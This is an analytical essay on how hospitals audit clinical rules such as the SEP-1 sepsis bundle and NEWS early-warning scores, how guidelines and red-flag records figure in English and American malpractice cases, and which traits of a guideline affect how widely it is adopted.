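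Townsend and colleagues matched patients on many characteristics, but those whose care failed the measure were still much more likely to have septic shock, in which blood pressure stays dangerously low. Among patients with shock, 38% of those who received the full six-hour bundle died, compared with 35% of the others. If the bundle saved as many lives as the headline result suggests, this group should have shown some benefit.

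Patients with vague symptoms are another source of bias. Doctors recognise their sepsis later and are less sure of it, so these patients often don't get the full bundle. They also die more often for other reasons. Townsend and colleagues saw no need to adjust for this, because auditors set time zero only after a doctor has noted a suspected infection. Ford and colleagues replied that auditors disagree about time zero in almost two-thirds of cases.

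A newer study also raises doubts about whether compliance improves survival. Of 590 adults at four academic hospitals, 56.8% received compliant care, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Another study questions SEP-1 bundle*. *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that patients with non-compliant care were older and had more complicated illnesses. Once the researchers accounted for this, compliance no longer predicted survival.

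The before-and-after studies are more useful for judging the audit, because a hospital's mix of patients usually changes slowly. The two that allowed for existing trends found that SEP-1 led to more lactate tests or antibiotic treatment, but no fall in deaths. In one, admissions to intensive care also rose. Both studies used data from before results affected payment, so they can't show what effect the payment link has had since 2025.

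The Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) worries that SEP-1 leads doctors to give antibiotics to patients who don't need them, which encourages resistant bacteria. In 2023 it and five other organisations asked CMS to retire the measure and judge hospitals on outcomes. CMS has moved partly in that direction with a proposal to count readmissions within 30 days of a sepsis stay, starting in fiscal year 2029 (PolicyRisk, 2026). Hospitals have also objected to outcome measures. Critics of a planned measure of 30-day sepsis deaths said it was outdated and conflicted with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's definition.

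### Rory's Regulations in New York

New York State began auditing sepsis care before CMS did. Rory Staunton, aged 12, died of sepsis in 2012 after an emergency department diagnosed a stomach upset and sent him home. The following year the state adopted regulations now called Rory's Regulations. Every hospital had to adopt protocols for recognising and treating sepsis, train its staff to use them, and report compliance and patient outcomes to the state health department. The adult bundle resembled SEP-1, but Ford and colleagues note that it allowed six hours for the fluid instead of three.

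Levy and colleagues (2018) found that, among patients whose doctors had started the protocol, the share who received the full three-hour bundle rose from 53% to 65% in just over two years. Deaths in hospital, adjusted for how ill patients were, fell from 28.8% to 24.4%. Seymour and colleagues (2017) studied 49,331 patients at 149 New York hospitals and found that the odds of death were 4% higher for each extra hour staff took to complete the bundle. Giving antibiotics later carried a similar risk, but finishing the fluid later did not. Ford and colleagues object that the study had no true control group, because it left out patients who never received the full bundle.

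The best evidence on the regulations comes from Kahn and colleagues (2019), who compared New York with four states that had no such rules, using about a million sepsis admissions from 2011 to 2015. The death rate fell from 26.3% to 22.0% in New York and from 22.0% to 19.1% in the other states. By the end of the study, New York's rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than the trend in the other states would predict (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 5.4). Infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a common result of heavy antibiotic use, fell relative to the other states, whereas critics of sepsis mandates would expect them to rise.

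This is stronger evidence than any for SEP-1, because it has a comparison group and accounts for earlier trends. But New York started with a higher death rate, so it had more room to improve. Its hospitals also had to report deaths and knew the state would publish their results, and a widely known case had prompted the rule. Any of these could have contributed as much as the bundle did.

### Audits of emergency calls

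Telephone triage is easier to audit than care on a hospital ward because the service records the calls. In 2025, NHS 111 advice lines and some ambulance services in England were still using scripted questions called NHS Pathways, while ambulance services in many countries were using the Medical Priority Dispatch System. The scripts ask about immediate threats to life first, and some answers, such as "he isn't breathing", are enough to send an ambulance.

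Auditors listen to a sample of each call handler's recordings and check whether the handler asked the right questions and entered the answers correctly. The International Academies of Emergency Dispatch, which maintains the dispatch system, sorts reviewed calls into five grades of compliance. An accredited centre may have no more than 7% of its calls in the lowest grade and no more than 10% in each of the next two. Handlers usually receive feedback or retraining as a result.

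A ward audit relies on records written by the nurse being audited, but a call audit can check the handler's entries against a recording. If a caller says that her husband has turned blue and the handler enters "breathing normally", the auditor can hear the mistake.

A good audit score shows only that the handler followed the script. To learn whether the script identified the right patients, the service has to link calls to what ambulance crews or hospitals later found. Heward, Damiani and Hartley-Sharpe (2004) did this for cardiac arrests in London. Call handlers recognised many more arrests after the ambulance service introduced the dispatch system, and recognition improved as compliance rose. The study covered only one service and one condition, and a cardiac arrest is unusually easy to confirm afterwards.

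### Errors in the record

An audit is only as accurate as the charts it uses. The Oxford ward's rule called for an alert if any single reading scored 3 or the total was at least 4. Readings met this rule 1,554 times, but in 515 of these cases, one in three, staff did not record a score high enough to trigger an alert. Mistakes were most common when a patient first became unstable. After three or more totals of zero in a row, staff mis-scored 55% of the first sets that broke the run, compared with 3% of sets within it. An audit of only the overall error rate, about 17% of complete sets, would not show this pattern.

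Some of these errors may have reflected good judgement, with nurses scoring patients too low because they had noticed them improving. After staff wrongly recorded no alert, the next set of readings was below the alert level 73% of the time, compared with 46% after a correct alert. But mistakes probably also cluster near the threshold, where patients often return to normal on their own, so judgement may explain less of the difference than it seems to.

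### Triggers that nobody answers

A correctly recorded trigger still needs someone to respond. Smith, Redfern and colleagues (2020), in *The association between nurse staffing levels and a failure to respond*, studied 32 wards of one English hospital over three years. The hospital's protocol required a doctor to see patients with a NEWS total above 7 within 30 minutes. The researchers allowed four hours but found a response to only 50% of these scores. For totals above 6, they allowed 16 hours and found a response to 84%.

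The electronic records did not show doctors' visits, so the researchers inferred a response if the patient's score fell, the patient went to intensive care, or staff began end-of-life care. They would have recorded no response if a doctor arrived in ten minutes and treated the patient but the score stayed at 9, and a response if a patient improved without help. The true response rate could therefore be well above or below 50%.

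For totals above 7, each extra hour of registered nurses' time per patient per day was associated with about 2% fewer failures. This is a small difference, since an extra hour would add about a fifth to the average of 4.75 hours. Extra time from nursing assistants had no clear effect, and neither group's staffing mattered for the measure that used totals above 6. The researchers suggest that assistants can take readings but usually lack the training to act on them.

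These results suggest that understaffing may cause some failures but is not the main cause. Earlier research also attributed failures to inexperience, hierarchy and nurses' fear of a hostile reaction when they ask for help. A compliance rate doesn't distinguish between these causes, so a manager who sees a low rate still has to find out why.

### Care that satisfies the auditor

When payment depends on a measure, staff have a reason to write notes for the auditor as well as for colleagues. Under SEP-1, the wording of those notes can decide whether a patient's care passes. Suppose a patient receives antibiotics at 13:10. One auditor reads the notes and sets time zero at 10:00, so the antibiotics miss the three-hour limit by ten minutes and the care fails. Another auditor sets time zero at 10:20, and the care passes. A hospital can therefore improve its pass rate by teaching doctors to write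 clearer notes, without treating anyone sooner.

A hospital can also improve its rate by treating more people. A doctor unsure whether a breathless patient has pneumonia or heart failure can protect the hospital's results by giving antibiotics and fluid immediately. If the patient turns out to have heart failure, the fluid may harm her, but she will not appear in the results because hospitals select SEP-1 cases from patients with a final diagnosis of sepsis. The English payment similarly left out everyone who never reached critical care.

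It is hard to know how often this happens. According to a March 2026 notice for a Missouri Rural Health Information Center webinar, many health systems manage sepsis mainly to avoid penalties, which can lengthen stays and crowd emergency departments. The notice was an advertisement for advice on the subject, so it is weak evidence. The rise in testing and treatment after SEP-1 is better documented, but some of the patients treated needed it.

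### Problems outside the rule

Compliance rates don't cover dangers that the rule doesn't mention. A patient with a perforated bowel may have severe pain but nearly normal vital signs for hours, and an audit of NEWS2 would find nothing wrong with his care. Partly for this reason, NICE recommends that either a score or clinical concern be enough to start a response.

Hospitals can find such cases by investigating harm instead of checking whether staff followed the rule. CHFT reported 34 serious incidents in 2023/24 and classified five as poor care of a deteriorating patient, including failures to act on symptoms or to escalate. Investigators who begin with a death can ask what staff saw and why nobody acted. They learn more about each case than an auditor does, but they examine few cases and choose them because they ended badly. They also cannot produce a rate that a regulator could compare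 between hospitals.

### Why outsiders prefer rules they can count

Two well-known books suggest why institutions accept measures with such obvious gaps. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to numbers and fixed rules when outsiders don't trust their judgement, and he called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". His main example was the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and harbours. When railways, power companies and rival agencies challenged its projects, the Corps developed increasingly strict rules for calculating costs and benefits. French state engineers, whose authority was more secure, also used numbers but kept more room for discretion.

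New York fits this argument well. A child died after doctors had used their judgement, the public lost trust, and the state required hospitals to write protocols and report figures. Emergency calls fit too, since many call handlers have no clinical qualification and can't defend a decision by citing clinical expertise. SEP-1 came from a payer that has to compare thousands of hospitals it can't visit regularly.

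NEWS fits Porter's argument less well, because a prestigious medical college designed it without being forced to by a regulator. But Porter also argued that numbers help people communicate across distance, which matches the college's hope for a common language and comparable records. The doctors who want CMS to retire SEP-1 accept counting, but they want CMS to count outcomes. An outcome measure leaves them free to decide how to treat each patient, and Porter expected secure professions to defend that discretion.

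In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power argued that auditors often check an organisation's systems for controlling its work instead of the work itself, and that organisations reshape themselves to be easy to audit. He described two ways this can go wrong: decoupling, in which an organisation produces records for the auditor while its real work carries on unchanged, and colonisation, in which the auditor's priorities take over the work.

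The English payment for 2022/23 risked decoupling, because a hospital could earn it just by writing down times. NHS England then added time limits, which suggests it saw the problem. SEP-1 looks more like colonisation. Doctors ordered more tests and gave more antibiotics, so the effect went well beyond paperwork, but patients don't seem to have lived longer. New York fits a pessimistic reading of Power least well, because deaths fell there after the state imposed an audit.

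Both arguments explain why outsiders want explicit rules, but not why one sign should be enough to trigger action. The English payment relied on total scores, while SEP-1 and the New York rules relied on combinations of signs. Of the audited systems, only the telephone scripts depend heavily on single answers. They would probably do so even without audit, because a call handler can't take a patient's blood pressure.

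## Legal defence: what following or breaking a rule does in court

A lawsuit concerns one patient's care, usually years after something went wrong, rather than compliance across hundreds of patients. To win a negligence claim in England or the United States, the patient has to prove that the clinician's care fell below the required standard (a breach of duty) and that the breach caused harm. A written rule matters mainly to the question of breach, which it can make easier to prove or deny, depending on what the clinician did and wrote down.

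### How English judges assess a doctor

English judges still use the test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). Under this test, a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors in her field accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree.

In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added a limit by holding that a judge may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis. A two-year-old boy in hospital with croup had two episodes of severe trouble breathing. Each time a nurse called the senior registrar, who did not come, and the boy later had a cardiac arrest that damaged his brain. The registrar said that even if she had come, she would not have put a tube into his windpipe, the step that could have saved him. An expert supported that choice, and the family lost.

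Neither test gives a guideline legal force of its own. Lawyers use guidelines as evidence of what responsible doctors do, normally through expert witnesses. A rule carries most weight when the experts on both sides agree that every competent doctor would have followed it, because no responsible body of opinion then supports a doctor who broke it.

### Two missed cases of cauda equina syndrome

Experts often agree in this way about cauda equina syndrome, in which a slipped disc presses on the nerves at the base of the spine. Prompt surgery can prevent permanent damage to the bladder, bowel and sexual function. Medical Protection, which defends doctors, says missed cases come up "again and again" in its casebook.

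In the High Court case *Shaw v Stead* (2019), the experts and the defendant agreed that a GP who sees a patient with acute low back pain must check for four red flags. These are a change in sensation in the saddle area, a change in bladder or bowel function, severe or worsening leg weakness, and pain or altered sensation in both legs. A GP who fails to refer a patient with any one of them is in breach of duty. This referral rule was therefore the legal standard, and the judge only had to decide whether a flag was present.

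Kerry Shaw, a teaching assistant, saw Dr Andrew Stead at an out-of-hours surgery in May 2013, two days after a pupil kicked her and she fell. Stead wrote "no red flags" and diagnosed sciatica. Two days later she needed emergency surgery. By the trial he could not remember her visit, so he relied on his note and his usual practice of asking about every red flag before writing those words. The GP experts accepted that a reasonable doctor might use this shorthand.

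The judge did not accept that the note proved the flags were absent. Shaw had arrived in a wheelchair and needed help to get onto the couch, but neither fact was in the note. Stead had argued in his written defence that she probably wasn't in a wheelchair because the note didn't mention one. Shaw vividly remembered wetting the floor that morning after failing to pass urine, and the judge believed her. The telephone notes that Stead had in front of him also recorded numbness in both legs, which was on the agreed list. The judge found that Stead had missed red flags and was in breach of duty. She postponed the question of whether earlier surgery would have helped.

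The claimant in *Rebecca Hepworth v Dr Amanda Coates* (2025) had a red flag, as Shaw did, but she lost in the High Court. Hepworth, a 27-year-old flight attendant, saw her GP, Dr Coates, on 5 November 2018 and had emergency surgery five days later. She claimed more than £5 million. Two days before the appointment, she had messaged her boyfriend that she was numb around her buttocks and genitals. The judge found that the numbness was real and lasted until the operation.

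Hepworth lost because the judge found that Coates had asked her about saddle numbness. Coates had attended a course covering the syndrome the day before Hepworth's first visit, and her notes of two earlier consultations recorded questions about the red flags. A physiotherapist who saw Hepworth two days after the disputed appointment also wrote that she had no saddle numbness. The judge thought it unlikely that both clinicians had failed to ask properly. He concluded that Hepworth, who was in severe pain, had overlooked the numbness and answered no. A GP who asks the right question in words the patient understands has met the standard, even if the patient gives the wrong answer.

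Both doctors had recorded that there were no red flags, so an auditor would have passed both. In court, that record helped only the doctor whose account fitted the other evidence. Even a successful defence takes a lot of work. Kings Chambers' *Sarah Pritchard KC successfully defends GP at trial in cauda equina claim* reports that the Hepworth trial lasted 12 days, with 7 witnesses of fact and 17 experts.

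The experts in Hepworth's case also said that a competent GP would investigate any single red flag and refer the patient urgently unless there was a simple explanation. Unlike the rule in Shaw's case, this one leaves a doctor some room to weigh other findings.

### When the record helps the patient

A careful note can also prove a breach. In the High Court case *Chelsea Williams v Daniel Wilkison* (2026), an osteopath recorded that his patient was numb into the groin and could not feel the paper when she wiped herself. He thought she had cauda equina syndrome, but instead of sending her straight to hospital, he told her to call 999 if she got worse. He admitted the breach before she started proceedings.

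She still had to prove that the delay harmed her. She saw the osteopath between 5 and 6 pm and had surgery at 4:10 pm the next day. The spinal experts thought that a delay of six hours or less would have made no material difference, so her claim could depend on when she would have reached an operating theatre if she had been given the right advice. Her side valued the claim at £873,395 and his side valued it at £86,571. *Late amendment refused in clinical negligence cauda equina claim* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 8 May 2026 the judge refused to let her change her case on this point shortly before trial.

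A ticked box on a form can become evidence. Medical Protection describes a GP who ticked "red flag" on a request for a spinal scan. The patient argued that the tick showed she had red flags that day. The GP said she had ticked the box only to get the patient a faster appointment.

### The American standard of care

In the United States, malpractice law varies by state, and juries decide many of the cases that reach trial. Patients usually need an expert witness to say what the standard of care was. The traditional standard was what doctors customarily did. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law often influence courts, approved its first Restatement devoted to medical malpractice. The Restatement defines reasonable care as conduct that medical peers regard as competent (Peters, 2024, *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice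 Standard of Care*).

The difference matters when many doctors skip a check. If most GPs never asked about saddle numbness, a standard based on custom would protect a GP who didn't ask. Under the Restatement, the GP could lose if competent doctors consider the question necessary. Courts may be slow to change, since states can adopt the Restatement in part or not at all. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice.

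Under the Restatement, evidence that a doctor followed a relevant and authoritative guideline may be enough for a jury to find that she met the standard of care, even without expert testimony. A patient who shows that a doctor broke a guideline still needs an expert.

*In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (Hall, 2026) illustrates this with breast screening. A national task force recommends a mammogram every two years for women at ordinary risk. Suppose a doctor tells such a patient that she doesn't need one every year, and she has advanced cancer 20 months after her last scan. The doctor can use the task force's recommendation to get the defence before a jury. If the patient relies only on the American Cancer Society's advice to screen annually, her claim fails for lack of evidence.

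*A Bridge Too Far* (Stewart and Peck, 2025) argues that this lets doctors use guidelines to defend themselves but doesn't let patients use them to prove negligence. It also objects that guidelines often conflict, that some guideline writers have conflicts of interest, and that a lawyer cannot cross-examine a document. Hall, who helped to draft the Restatement, replies that patients can still call experts to attack a guideline, and that doctors will usually need an expert anyway to show that it is authoritative. Hall defends the unequal treatment by arguing that there is often more than one reasonable way to treat a patient, so breaking one guideline doesn't prove negligence.

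That defence works well for screening intervals and less well for the strongest red flags. In both English trials, the expert evidence left clinicians no reasonable option but to act on new saddle numbness. A patient whose new saddle numbness was ignored should therefore have little trouble finding an expert to support her claim, although she would still have to pay the expert's fee.

### Breaking the hospital's own rule

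A separate American law, the Emergency Medical Treatment and Active Labor Act (EMTALA), makes a hospital's written procedures much more important. Congress passed it in 1986 after reports that hospitals were turning away uninsured patients. Hospitals that take part in Medicare must give everyone who comes to the emergency department an "appropriate" screening examination and stabilise any emergency they find. The Act does not define "appropriate", so courts look at the hospital's own procedures.

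*Cruz-Queipo v. Hospital Español Auxilio Mutuo De Puerto Rico* (2005), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Puerto Rico, concerned a man who went to hospital with pain in his chest, arm and wrist. The hospital's triage policy put chest pain with stable vital signs in the second most urgent of four categories. The triage doctor put him in the least urgent category, which included back and muscle pain. Another doctor ordered an electrocardiogram, read it as normal and sent him home. He had a heart attack the next day.

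The hospital argued that this was at most ordinary malpractice, which EMTALA does not cover. The medical notes did not mention chest pain, but at that stage the court had to assume that he had reported it. On that assumption, the hospital had not followed its own policy, and the court sent the case back so that it could go to a jury.

The First Circuit's *Cruz-Vázquez v. Mennonite General Hospital* (2013) concerned a woman bleeding in the third trimester of pregnancy. The hospital's protocol for such patients required examinations and blood tests. The emergency doctor found that she had no pain and a closed cervix, phoned her obstetrician and discharged her. Her baby was born the next day and died two days later. A lower court dismissed the claim, treating the decision to skip the tests as medical judgement.

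The appeals court reinstated the claim. It accepted that an obstetrician's judgement can help show that a patient differs from those a protocol covers, but held that a hospital cannot use that judgement to "entirely bypass" its duty to screen patients equally. In effect, the bleeding alone triggered the protocol, and two reassuring findings did not excuse the hospital from following it. The court left open whether the hospital had broken the law, because the doctors might have had a good reason to treat her differently.

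The same judgment separates this situation from others in which a hospital misses an emergency.

| What happened | Screening claim under EMTALA |
|---|---|
| Staff noticed the sign but did not follow the protocol for it | Can go to trial |
| Staff did not notice the sign | Usually fails |
| Staff followed the protocol but made the wrong diagnosis | Usually fails |
| The hospital had no protocol | The patient needs other evidence that staff treated her differently from similar patients |

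Patients whose EMTALA claims fail can still sue for malpractice. But the table shows that hospitals have an incentive to write vague protocols, because precise ones make unequal treatment easier to prove. In an earlier case that the court discussed, a man died of a blood clot after treatment for injuries from a car accident. His family relied on a policy that told staff only to take a "complete history", and they could not show that staff had screened him differently from other patients.

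EMTALA therefore gives hospitals a strong reason to follow their own written rules, but also a reason to write fewer. It doesn't favour single-sign triggers over aggregate scores, because a policy requiring a call at a NEWS2 total of 7 would bind a hospital in the same way.

### Do guidelines protect doctors or convict them?

*Practice Guidelines and Malpractice Litigation* (Hyams, 1995) reviewed 259 patients' claims against doctors insured by two American companies. Guidelines played a part in only 17. Lawyers used them against the doctor in 12 and in the doctor's defence in 4. In a survey of 578 malpractice lawyers, respondents also reported that guidelines were used more often against doctors (54% of cases) than for them (23%).

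These figures probably understate how often guidelines protect doctors. The lawyers also reported that a guideline favourable to the doctor could persuade them not to sue, and claims that are never brought do not appear in an insurer's files. A review of those files is therefore more likely to find doctors who broke guidelines than doctors whom guidelines protected.

Obstetric records avoid part of this problem because they include patients who did not sue. Ransom and colleagues (2003) compared 290 deliveries that led to claims with 262 that did not, all in one large health system. Staff had departed from the system's written pathway in about 43% of the deliveries with claims and 12% of the others. Following the pathway may have prevented injuries and lawsuits. However, staff have more reasons to depart from a pathway in difficult deliveries, which go wrong more often, so the difference overstates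 the effect of following the pathway by an unknown amount.

Some reformers wanted the law to guarantee this protection. Havighurst, a law professor writing in 1991, described hopes that guidelines would reduce the pressure on doctors to practise defensively. Maine tried the idea in a demonstration project for most of the 1990s. Doctors in a few specialties could sign up to guidelines and use compliance as a defence, but patients could not use the same guidelines against them. One guideline for emergency doctors covered when an injured patient did not need a neck X-ray. Doctors hardly ever used the defence in a claim, and state officials found no measurable effect on claims, settlement costs or insurance premiums.

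A later study of 266 claims in Oregon suggests why such laws have so little effect. Kachalia and colleagues (2014) estimated that a legal safe harbour for doctors who followed guidelines would have changed the outcome in about 1% of the claims. Most claims did not involve a doctor who had followed a clear, relevant guideline and still had to pay.

Michelle Mello's article *Of Swords and Shields* (2001) was more sceptical of using guidelines in court. Mello argued that guidelines are poor evidence that a doctor was negligent, because they may not reflect what competent doctors do. But a law that let only doctors use them would be unfair to patients, so Mello recommended restricting their use by both sides. The Restatement instead adopted a mild form of the one-sided approach.

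### How mock jurors treat ignored warnings

Few malpractice claims reach a jury, but lawyers settle the rest partly by guessing what a jury would do. Researchers have studied how jurors might decide by giving members of the public short accounts of a doctor who received advice from a computer.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged the doctor more leniently for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the system recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no similar leniency. Following the AI's advice and giving standard care both seemed to count in the doctor's favour, and doctors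 who did both were judged most leniently.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to that of a clinician who overrides a red flag. Participants read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. The table gives the share who thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care.

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
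| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50% | 64% |
| The AI flagged the problem | 73% | 79% |
| The AI flagged the problem, but half of its flags are false alarms | 49% | 73% |

Participants judged the radiologist considerably more harshly when the radiologist had overridden a correct warning than when there had been no warning. In the brain-bleed case, this difference disappeared when they learned how often the system was wrong. In the lung cancer case, that information reduced the difference much less.

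If real juries react the same way, a clinician who discounts a red flag takes a legal risk that has little to do with how well the sign predicts illness. Jurors who hear only that a flag was present may not realise that the sign is usually harmless. A defence lawyer could tell them, but only if someone has measured the false-alarm rate. The experiments can't show how much this matters in practice, because participants read a page or two alone, while jurors hear days of evidence and decide together.

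### Why clinicians refer more than patients need

After a missed diagnosis, there is an injured patient, a clinician named in the chart, and a moment when that clinician could have acted differently. The harm from false alarms is harder to see. Hundreds of people each lose an afternoon, the waiting list for the scanner grows, and someone farther down the list gets a diagnosis a week late. That person is very unlikely to trace the delay to an unnecessary referral, let alone sue over it. A clinician makes a defensive decision by choosing the option that is most self-protective when another would be better for the patient.

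If a miss does 40 times as much harm to patients as a false alarm, referral is worthwhile above a risk of 2.4%. If the clinician feels the full harm of a miss, through guilt and fear of a lawsuit, but only a tenth of the harm of a false alarm, then a miss is 400 times as bad for her and her threshold falls to 0.25%. If she felt a tenth of both harms, her threshold would stay at 2.4%, because it depends only on the ratio between them.

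This affects both the use and design of danger-sign lists. On the ten-sign list examined earlier, a patient with exactly one sign has a 0.4% chance of being seriously ill. That risk is too low to justify referral at the patients' threshold but high enough at the clinician's. Including the tenth sign adds 258 false alarms for each extra ill patient found. A committee that weighed the errors as patients do would therefore leave it out, but one would keep it if its members expected blame for every miss and felt little of the harm from false alarms.

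Several studies have looked for this behaviour in emergency departments and hospitals. Katz and colleagues (2005) found that emergency doctors who were more afraid of malpractice claims were less likely to send home low-risk patients with possible heart trouble. Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied American military hospitals, where active-duty service members cannot sue over their treatment. Hospital spending was about 5% lower when patients could not sue, with no measurable harm to them.

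Changing the law doesn't reliably change how cautiously doctors practise. Texas, Georgia and South Carolina made emergency doctors liable only for gross negligence, which is much harder to prove. Waxman and colleagues (2014) found that doctors there ordered scans and admitted patients at about the same rate as before, though charges fell slightly in Georgia. Doctors may not have trusted the new law, or they may have worried more about complaints, their reputation and the patient than about damages. Legal defence is therefore only part of the reason for caution, and perhaps a small part.

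A written rule can also make clinicians' decisions less defensive when it specifies what they may safely leave out. Maine tried this with its neck X-ray guideline. A GP who has an accepted list of red flags can ask about each one, record the negative answers and send a patient with back pain home with advice on when to return. Without the list, she might order a scan to protect herself.

### When fear of blame improves care

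Fear of blame can also make clinicians do things they should be doing anyway. It takes a GP about a minute to ask a patient whether she can feel the toilet paper when she wipes, and the answer may save her from permanent incontinence. False alarms place almost no burden on patients when the law only requires doctors to ask. The burden comes later, when doctors have to refer everyone who answers yes. Blame is therefore most useful for enforcing quick checks, and most likely to do harm when it forces doctors into an expensive response to a weak sign.

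There is some evidence that legal standards can raise the quality of care. Many American states switched from judging doctors by local practice to judging them by a national standard. Frakes and Jena (2016) found signs that care improved where the switch required doctors to meet a higher standard, but no sign that it got worse where the new standard arguably allowed lower quality. This fits the idea that the law can improve the worst care without controlling the rest.

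Organisations can also learn from claims what goes wrong. NHS Resolution, the body that handles claims against the NHS, tells English hospitals and clinics in its leaflet *Did you know Cauda Equina* (2020) to review their past cauda equina claims and share the lessons with all clinicians. This helps only if staff report what happened, which they have reason not to do if they expect blame.

### Protecting the clinician or the institution

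A rule that protects a clinician can leave the hospital open to a lawsuit. In England, patients normally sue the NHS trust for mistakes by its staff. NHS Resolution's *Case of note* describes a claim by a patient in Portsmouth who alleged that a consultant radiologist had misread a spinal scan. The radiologist gave evidence, but the trust was the defendant. Stead and Coates, as GPs, were sued in their own names. In the US, EMTALA lets patients sue the hospital but not the individual doctor.

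American malpractice law focuses more on individuals. Hall's *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* describes courts that still divide responsibility sharply between professionals, even though teams now provide much of the care. Courts have been slow to hold institutions responsible for badly designed systems. A hospital may therefore benefit from a rule that shows exactly which doctor failed to act, especially if it doesn't employ that doctor.

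In a hypothetical case, a nurse counts 34 breaths a minute and calls the emergency team at 2:00 am, as hospital policy requires. She records the call, but nobody comes until 5:00 am. The policy and her note give her a strong defence, but they also show that the hospital missed its own 30-minute limit. If she had not called, the record would be evidence against her instead, though an English trust would still have to pay for her mistake.

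In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college football player broke his leg, and after a doctor put it in plaster, his toes became swollen, dark and cold. The nurses did not check his circulation often enough or alert hospital managers when the doctor failed to act, and he lost part of the leg. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the hospital. It held that the jury could consider the hospital's own bylaws, along with licensing and accreditation standards, as evidence of what the hospital should have done.

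Many NHS hospitals adopted response times for NEWS even though they often miss them. A hospital seeking only legal protection would avoid a rule it could not staff, so other motives must have mattered, including national pressure to use the score. NHS Resolution advises organisations to make sure their local guidance complements NICE's. This lets a trust show that it chose a nationally accepted rule, but doesn't help if its staff fail to follow it.

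## Whether easy rules are adopted more often

If ease of teaching and checking drives adoption, doctors and hospitals should adopt easy rules more often than hard ones that work equally well. Researchers have tested this mainly by comparing recommendations within clinical guidelines. A group of Canadian decision rules provides a closer test, because one research team developed them by the same methods and some spread much further than others.

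### Traits that help an innovation spread

Much of this research borrows its terms from the American sociologist Everett Rogers, whose book *Diffusion of Innovations* first appeared in 1962. Rogers came to describe five traits that affect how fast a new practice spreads: its advantage over the old one, its compatibility with people's values and habits, its complexity, its trialability (whether people can try it on a small scale before committing to it) and its observability (whether others can see its results).

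The more complex a rule is, the harder it generally is to teach. Single-sign triggers are simple, and they are also easy to trial, since one ward can try a breathing-rate limit for a month and then drop it. Their benefits are hard to see, though, because nothing visible happens when a nurse's call prevents a cardiac arrest, and most patients who set off the trigger would have been fine anyway. Even if a rule is easy to audit, its benefits can remain hard to see, because an audit doesn't show whether the rule worked.

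### Compliance with easy and hard recommendations

Grilli and Lomas (1994), in *EVALUATING THE MESSAGE*, collected 143 recommendations from 23 studies of how often clinicians followed official guidelines. Average compliance was 54.5%. The researchers rated each recommended procedure as high or low on complexity, trialability and observability, and found that complexity and trialability helped to predict compliance.

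Four years later, *Attributes of clinical guidelines that influence use of guidelines in general practice* (Grol, Dalhuijsen and colleagues, 1998) examined 12,880 decisions by 61 Dutch GPs. After each relevant consultation, the GPs recorded what they had done, and the researchers compared this with 47 recommendations from national guidelines. The GPs followed the recommendations in 61% of decisions. The table shows the traits that lowered compliance in the two studies.

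| Trait of the recommendation | Study | Compliance with the trait | Compliance without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex procedure | Grilli and Lomas | 42% | 56% |
| Hard to try out | Grilli and Lomas | 37% | 56% |
| Controversial | Grol and colleagues | 35% | 68% |
| Vague | Grol and colleagues | 36% | 67% |
| Requires a change of routine | Grol and colleagues | 44% | 67% |
| Not based on research evidence | Grol and colleagues | 57% | 71% |

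The result for complexity only weakly supports the idea that ease matters. Judging from the averages, only about 14 of the 143 recommendations counted as complex and about 8 as hard to try, so each comparison depends on a small group. Grilli and Lomas also rated the procedure rather than the rule for when to use it. A recommendation to perform difficult surgery on anyone with a certain sign would count as complex, even though the sign might be easy to teach. Together, all the characteristics they considered, including medical specialty, explained at most 47% of the variation in compliance.

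Complexity made some difference in the Dutch study, but the three traits that best explained compliance were controversy, vagueness and the need to change routines. Together these three explained 17% of the variance, which is not unusually small when the outcome is a single yes-or-no decision. Even the 31-point gap in compliance between vague and clear recommendations accounts for only about 6% of the variance by itself.

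Vagueness is the trait most closely related to auditability, because an auditor cannot easily check a recommendation that doesn't say exactly what to do. It may also have affected the measurement, since a GP can sincerely believe she is following a vague recommendation while a researcher counts her decision as a departure from it. Like the audit evidence, the result supports explicit rules over loose advice, but not single signs over scores.

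In a 1997 audit of 200 Dutch GPs, complexity was more closely tied to compliance. A panel of 12 GPs rated 96 recommendations, and researchers compared those followed at least 70% of the time with those followed 60% of the time or less. Of the well-followed recommendations, 12% belonged to a complex decision tree, compared with 25% of the poorly followed ones, and 7% required new skills, compared with 22%. Ease of use mattered more for recommendations about diagnosis than for those about treatment, and red flags concern diagnosis and referral.

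Hospital doctors in Scotland also followed recommendations more often when these fitted their values and routines. *Attributes of clinical recommendations that influence change in practice* (Foy, MacLennan and colleagues, 2002) studied 42 recommendations at 16 gynaecology units, before and after consultants received a summary of their unit's performance. Compliance was lower for recommendations that clashed with the doctors' values, but it also rose more for these after the feedback. This may be partly because it had more room to rise. *Audit and Feedback Interventions*, a summary by Canada's health research agency, CIHR, notes that feedback generally has larger effects when compliance starts low. Still, the Scottish result suggests that audit can help to spread a rule that clinicians dislike. Ease of audit may therefore help a rule spread more by letting managers put pressure on doctors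 than by making the rule attractive to them.

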